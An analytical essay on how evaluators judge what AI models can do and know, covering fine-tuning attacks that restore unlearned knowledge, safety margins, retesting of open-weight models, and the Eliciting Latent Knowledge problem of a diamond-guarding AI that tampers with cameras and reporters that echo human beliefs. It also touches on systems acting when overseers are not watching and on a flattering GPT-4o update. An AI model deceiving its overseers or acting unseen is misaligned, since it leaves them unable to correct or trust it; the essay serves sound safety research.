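| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | The model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one |

An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models answered well. Circuit-breaking helped to prevent this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it, so the model may add little. Still, the figure of 300 million tokens describes the effort required by one method, and an attacker will look for the easiest.

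### Leaving a safety margin

An evaluator who suspects that the attacker has more resources can lower her pass mark by a margin m and report that the model cannot do the task only if

S(b) < δ − m

A margin of m points works if the attacker's extra resources would add no more than m points. In the invented example, a margin of 10 points would have lowered the pass mark from 50% to 40%, and the evaluator who reached 30% would still have reported "cannot". She would have needed a margin of at least 20 points to avoid reporting that.

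Che and colleagues suggest giving evaluators more access than attackers will have, as a safety margin like the one engineers leave when they design buildings to bear several times the expected load. If attackers can only write prompts, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, in the hope that fine-tuning will reveal at least as much as any prompt somebody might later discover.

Their experiments give this idea some support. They tried two fine-tuning attacks on each of 65 unlearned models, 64 of their own and one released by other researchers. The better of the two did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the models. AISI then contributed a prompt-based attack that it kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models, but the secret attack revealed more on the other five, about 8%. All 65 were versions of the same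 Llama model, so the failure rate could be quite different for other models.

This kind of margin suits a chatbot whose weights are secure. It can't help with published weights, because attackers then have the same access as the evaluators. The margin would instead have to allow for attackers with more money, better data or newer methods, and none of these experiments measures how many points those add. The gain can be very large, as Project Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo, and an evaluator who allowed for gains of that size could almost never report "cannot".

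Outsiders can't tell how far gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High danger level. METR asked for clear criteria for that level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. The published results place gpt-oss below o3 on most tests, but they don't show how far o3 was below High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the margin for gpt-oss in biology may have been small.

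### Extending the curve

An evaluator with scores at several budgets can fit a curve to them and estimate where it will cross δ. Wallace and colleagues did this for repeated attempts at professional-level hacking puzzles, and estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker using his own machines to search public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

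An estimate like this is more useful than a bare "cannot", because it gives the budget at which the verdict would change. But it assumes that the puzzles the model hasn't solved are like the ones it has. Suppose the model would solve one puzzle once in 1,000 attempts and could never solve another. After 12 attempts at each, there is about a 99% chance that it has solved neither, in which case the evaluator can't tell them apart. If more than a quarter of the puzzles are impossible for the model, it will never reach 75%, however many attempts it gets.

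The curve also describes only one method. Extrapolating it to twice the budget with the same method is reasonable, but going to 100 times the budget assumes that nobody finds a better method along the way.

Extrapolating from small models to large ones carries a similar risk. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models needed 0.39 million tokens of fine-tuning at 113 million parameters and 0.47 million at 224 million. If that rate of growth had continued, a model with 521 million parameters would have needed about 0.6 million tokens, but it needed 1.58 million. This error favoured the defender, though two data points could not have ruled out an error in the other direction.

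### Testing again

Since methods improve, a developer can also repeat its tests. Redwood Research suggests dividing a changing situation into short periods in which conditions are roughly fixed, and running the evaluation again in each. Several company policies have included rules for this kind of retesting. Retesting assumes that attackers won't improve much between tests, that evaluators learn about new methods at least as quickly as attackers do, and that the developer can act on a bad result.

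A developer that controls a model's weights can usually respond if someone discovers a new ability after release. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That was a problem with the model's behaviour, but a company could do the same for a newly discovered ability, or it could add filters or limit access.

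Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but it could not delete those copies or stop their owners from sharing them. If a test in 2027 showed that a new kind of fine-tuning made gpt-oss dangerous, the result could warn governments and guide decisions about later models, but it would not make the existing copies safer. The same is true of a closed model once somebody has stolen its weights.

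A developer that publishes weights therefore has to make its case before release, and the case has to hold for as long as anyone might want to misuse the model. That period could be fairly short. If a stronger open-weight model comes out a year later, an attacker has little reason to spend months on the old one. Wallace and colleagues see a danger in relying on this. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than those already available, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any of them looking like a large step. They recommend that developers also judge each model's absolute capabilities, which requires estimating what the best-resourced likely attacker could get out of it.

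## How does this resemble the problem of defining what a model knows?

Researchers who study what a model knows, rather than what it can do, must similarly decide how much effort to put into finding out. A model may hold information that never appears in its answers. If researchers try to extract a piece of information and fail, the model may lack it, or they may not have tried hard enough.

### The guarded diamond

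Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond by running a building full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system tests many sequences with the predictor and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

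Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let him take the diamond but leave the camera showing it on its pedestal. The diamond looks safe on camera in both cases, so people would approve either sequence.

The predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage from the second sequence. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues would add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer.

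Much of the argument depends on the word "knows," which Christiano and colleagues often put in quotation marks. They concentrate on cases that leave little room for doubt. They count a training method as failing if the model understands a question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. They think the model most likely knows better when it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences but denies that the event happened. Quickly swapping a diamond for a fake is clearly robbery, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, and they leave such cases aside.

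Christiano argues that even a solution limited to clear cases would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely, according to the abstract of his talk on an event page by Gerlach, also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

### Knowledge that is cheap to extract

A correct prediction is good evidence of knowledge in the diamond example, but researchers also want to determine what models know in cases that are harder to test. In 2021, Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, called for research on evaluating alignment, which is roughly whether a model does what its users want as well as it can. She wrote that determining what a model knows is hard in general, and suggested starting with particular kinds of knowledge.

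One of Barnes's examples concerns bugs in programs. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text it might write next. If a researcher can use these probabilities to tell which lines of a program contain bugs, Barnes would conclude that the model often "knows" that a line is wrong, even if it would write the same bug when asked for a program.

This suggests a general definition in which a model knows a fact if somebody can extract it with little enough effort. A model that can point out bugs after five labelled examples could probably recognise them already, whereas one that needs five million may have learned about bugs from the examples. Barnes's call repeats the definition of ability from OpenAI's Codex paper, which allows fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used. In the discussion below the call, one commenter applies the same idea to knowledge. If a model gets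 better at adding one-digit numbers after minimal training on three-digit sums, the commenter would take this as a sign that it already knew how to add them, though the commenter had no precise definition of "minimal".

The definitions of ability and knowledge then have the same form:

- A model *can do* a task at budget b if there is a procedure costing at most b that gets it to score at least δ.
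- A model *knows* the answers to a set of questions at budget b if there is a procedure costing at most b that gets at least a share δ of the right answers out of it.

When effort is measured in bits, ability is defined as (b, δ)-adaptability. Knowledge resembles ability in that a failed search doesn't prove a model lacks it. Even if a hundred probes (small models trained to read a fact from another model's internal activity) have failed, the next one might succeed.

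### Too small a budget and too large a one

A small budget can hide what a model knows, just as it hid Oak's hacking skills from the blue team. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at each point in space but has no single record of where the diamond is. A vault 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 5 metres high contains 500 million cubic centimetres. If the predictor has a record for each one, a probe that reads a few hundred records will probably find no diamond, and the researcher may conclude that the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is.

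A short program could go through all 500 million records and find it. So extracting this knowledge takes little effort if the researcher measures the length of the program, and more if she measures computation. As with ability, the verdict depends on how effort is measured as well as how much is allowed.

A large budget creates the opposite problem, because the procedure may produce the answer itself. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a model's internal activity to find out whether the model knows which numbers are prime. When the model reads "7,919", that activity has to carry the digits, so a large enough probe could recover them and do the divisions itself. The probe would then also be right about numbers it had never seen in training. Testing it on new numbers, the check that works for French vocabulary, would therefore not show whether the model or the probe had worked out the answer.

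The researcher could train the same kind of probe on a model with random parameters. If that probe does equally well, the original model's training contributed nothing. The comparison resembles Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of how much information a model contains about a task. She can make it only for questions whose answers she already knows, such as which numbers are prime, because she has to score both probes.

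In some cases, no budget avoids both problems. A predictor might simulate the vault atom by atom from a few physical laws, which could fit in a short program. A description of every arrangement of atoms that counts as a diamond, a thief or a working camera might be far longer, and an honest reporter would need something like it. A budget large enough for this reporter would also be enough to build the predictor several times over. Christiano and colleagues think the worst cases for ELK are ones like this, where translating the model's internal activity is more complex than the model itself. They write that the reporter can then easily "make up" the structure researchers are looking for.

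An evaluator concerned about misuse may not care whether a very long program, rather than the model, supplied an ability, as could have happened with SmolLM3's best maths score. But someone checking whether a diamond is safe has to care, because an answer the reporter made up is no evidence about the diamond.

### Answers nobody can check

When fine-tuning gets a model to solve a maths problem, the evaluator can check the solution. She may be unsure whether the model learned the method during fine-tuning, but she knows it can now solve the problem. In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the most important questions are ones people can't answer, so they can't check the model's answers in the same way.

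The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer. For example, a weak AI system could run the vault, so that any tampering would be easy to see. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get perfect scores on these questions. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe.

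The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people are right. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. More training questions of the same kind won't distinguish them. If people label some of the questions wrongly, the human simulator will score higher because it copies their mistakes.

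Choosing the reporter that needs less computation doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues show why with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People infer from these totals that objects are moving around the grid.

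The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up an object to say honestly whether the object is in a certain place. The length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules people use to reason about objects, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. The direct translator can therefore be the longer program when objects are large enough. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about computing time.

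Suppose the human simulator takes 1 million bits to specify and the direct translator takes 5 million. A researcher with a budget of 2 million bits could find a reporter that correctly answers every question she can check, but it would be the human simulator, not the direct translator she wanted. In an ability test, a shorter program with the same score is better evidence that the model already had most of what the task requires, but here it may mean that the reporter has learned to imitate the people who wrote the answers.

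Researchers can make the test harder by having a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The operator uses flaw 9, but an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would lose points for answering incorrectly.

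But a better imitation could check for all 100 flaws and get every answer right. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, because no operator could have put such an attack in the training data. Tests with password-locked models are limited in the same way.

Defining what a model knows differs from evaluating its capabilities partly in degree. Nobody can safely build a new weapon to check whether a model's plan would work, so evaluators have to use related tasks or ask experts to grade the plan. If evaluators fine-tune the model on those grades, it may learn to write plans that experts find convincing, much as the human simulator learns to give answers that people believe.

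### Google DeepMind's two limits

Shah and colleagues need a definition of knowledge because they define misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against its developer's intent. If the system didn't know, they call the harm a mistake, which requires different safeguards.

On their definition, a system knows a reason for its output if it could in principle predict that reason. Even if a language model can't put the reason into words, the reason counts as known if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's internal activity. The passage doesn't limit the probe's size, training data or cost. For dangerous abilities, by contrast, Shah and colleagues consider only as much effort as a threat actor could make.

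They acknowledge that this notion of knowledge is very broad. It even covers habits a system acquired in training, which they compare to a person's unconscious biases.

The missing limit doesn't matter for some of the examples. In one, an AI system tells a joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral. No probe could find the funeral in the system's internal activity because the system never received that information, so the joke is a mistake regardless of how much effort goes into the probe.

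A less clear example is an AI system that designs a new compound that turns out to be unexpectedly destructive. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake too, because the reason for the harm lies in the environment. But the system's internal activity could contain the compound's structure, and a large enough probe with enough training in chemistry might predict the danger from it. If such a probe counts as evidence of what the system knows, then the system "knew" the compound was dangerous, and the accident would be classified as misalignment.

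Shah and colleagues could reply that the prediction has to come from the AI system, so a probe that does the chemistry itself doesn't count. That seems right, but we would then have to decide how much of the work a probe may do. We would need to limit the probe's resources or find another way to separate its contribution from the model's.

This isn't a serious fault in the paper, since Shah and colleagues use the definition to sort risks by the safeguards they need, which doesn't require training a probe. The lack of a limit matters more for a safeguard they call *informed oversight*. They argue that overseers could rule out misalignment if the overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and were always right to endorse the output. A broad definition of knowledge makes this condition safer but harder to meet, because overseers have to find out everything that counts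 as known. A limit on effort would make their job easier but could exclude something they needed to know.

Shah and colleagues have a good reason to treat capability and knowledge differently. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to pay for prompts, computing and training data, so their resources suggest a limit on how much effort an evaluation should spend. But a model can act on what it knows without anyone eliciting that knowledge first, so a fact that would take researchers ten years to extract might still affect the model's choices every day.

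Christiano and colleagues want a solution to ELK that takes only a little more computing than training the model would have taken anyway, so that companies have no economic reason to use a riskier system instead. This limit reflects what developers can afford, so it would be strange to use it to define what a model knows. If computing became ten times cheaper, developers could extract more facts from the same model, but the model would not have learned anything.

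### Guarantees and estimates

A capability evaluator can accept a method that usually works, as fine-tuning did when Che and colleagues compared it with a secret prompt-based attack. Christiano and colleagues would reject a method for ELK if they could describe a single plausible case where it failed. They treat research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a situation, however unlikely, in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. In most of their examples, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They expect real models to be much messier, but argue that a good method should also work for a predictor this simple.

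They set this standard because a method that works on current models could fail soon after models begin to outsmart people. There might be little warning and not enough time to find a replacement. They also hope the standard will speed up research, since they can test an idea on a simplified example without waiting for an experiment.

But their guarantee would cover only clear cases, such as a diamond that is plainly missing. Capability evaluators accept weaker evidence but often have to judge unclear cases, such as a model that scores 61% after training on 50 examples.

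Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to oversee a powerful system before anyone had solved the problem, they would train several reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. This resembles how an evaluator tries several methods and keeps the best score, except that the overseers can't check an alarm the way an evaluator can check a success. Christiano and colleagues trust a lone alarm because they expect a bad reporter to repeat what people already believe. They warn that this reasoning would fail if the training rewarded reporters for saying frightening things.

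### Knowledge a model can use but not state

The discussion of Barnes's call raises a problem for any definition based on getting a model to state what it knows. A model might know a fact well enough to use it in its plans, yet no prompt or fine-tuning would get it to state the fact. The part that works out the fact might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers. The commenter compares this to subconscious knowledge in people. A touch typist may be unable to say which letter is to the left of B, although she can type it easily.

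Barnes mentions a milder possibility in the call itself. The probabilities a model gives to possible answers might be accurate, so that answers it gives a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time, but it might still write "95%" when a user asks how confident it is. The model would then have good information about its own reliability and use it to choose words, but not to describe itself.

In this case, the model knows the fact, but even the best procedure within the researcher's budget would fail to elicit it. This is a deeper problem than a failed search, where a better procedure might succeed within the same budget. If such cases are possible, being able to report a fact after a little training may be enough for knowing it, but it can't be necessary.

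The gap between what a model knows and what it can state matters little for misuse, because a criminal who wants a recipe needs the model to write it down. It matters much more for sabotage, because a system that had worked out when its overseers were not watching could act on that knowledge without being able to state it.

One response is to define knowledge by use. Barnes's call allows for this, since a model also counts as capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first. But another commenter objects that nobody can tell from the outside what a task requires, because the model may have found a different way to do it.

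The objection also applies to the diamond. The predictor might have learned only that the picture freezes whenever the system repeatedly reads a certain memory location. It could then predict the footage correctly, and know something that implies tampering, without having worked out that the camera has stopped showing the room.

One reply in the discussion is that this is close enough for practical purposes if the model would probably realise the rest after thinking about it or learning a small amount. That seems reasonable, but it again requires setting a budget for that thinking or learning. A model that needs one more step of reasoning to reach a conclusion nearly knows it, while one that needs a thousand steps is better described as able to work it out.

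The best reply to the original problem is to allow ways of extracting knowledge other than speech. If a fact changes what a model plans, then something in its internal activity must differ depending on whether the fact is true, and in principle a probe could detect the difference. Shah and colleagues' definition would count the fact as known even if the model could never state it. Some possible procedure can therefore always extract knowledge that affects a model's plans, although a researcher may lack the resources to run any procedure that works. A larger budget makes it more likely that she will find the knowledge, but also more likely that her probe will derive the fact independently of the model's knowledge.

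An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by testing whether the model uses the fact. For example, to find out whether a system in a simulated building knows where the guards are, she can move them without changing what people have told the system about them, and see whether it takes a different route. If its route reliably avoids the guards wherever she puts them, it is using information about their position, whatever it answers when she asks. This works only for facts that she has thought of and can change, so it wouldn't find an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

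The comparison suggests a better standard for knowledge than the effort needed to extract it. According to the commenter who raised the problem, the test is whether a model could use a fact in a plan to outsmart people who don't know it. The model would then have a role similar to the threat actor's in a misuse test, and researchers would count as knowledge whatever it can use with the time, tools and computing power it has in deployment. This would be harder to estimate than a threat actor's budget because researchers can't yet read most of a model's plans.

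Attempts to get a model to report a fact would still be useful evidence. The other commenter accepts that failing to elicit an ability by prompting or fine-tuning is some evidence that the model lacks it, but distinguishes doing arithmetic from *outputting* arithmetic. A model could add two numbers correctly as a step in planning a theft and still give the wrong total when asked.
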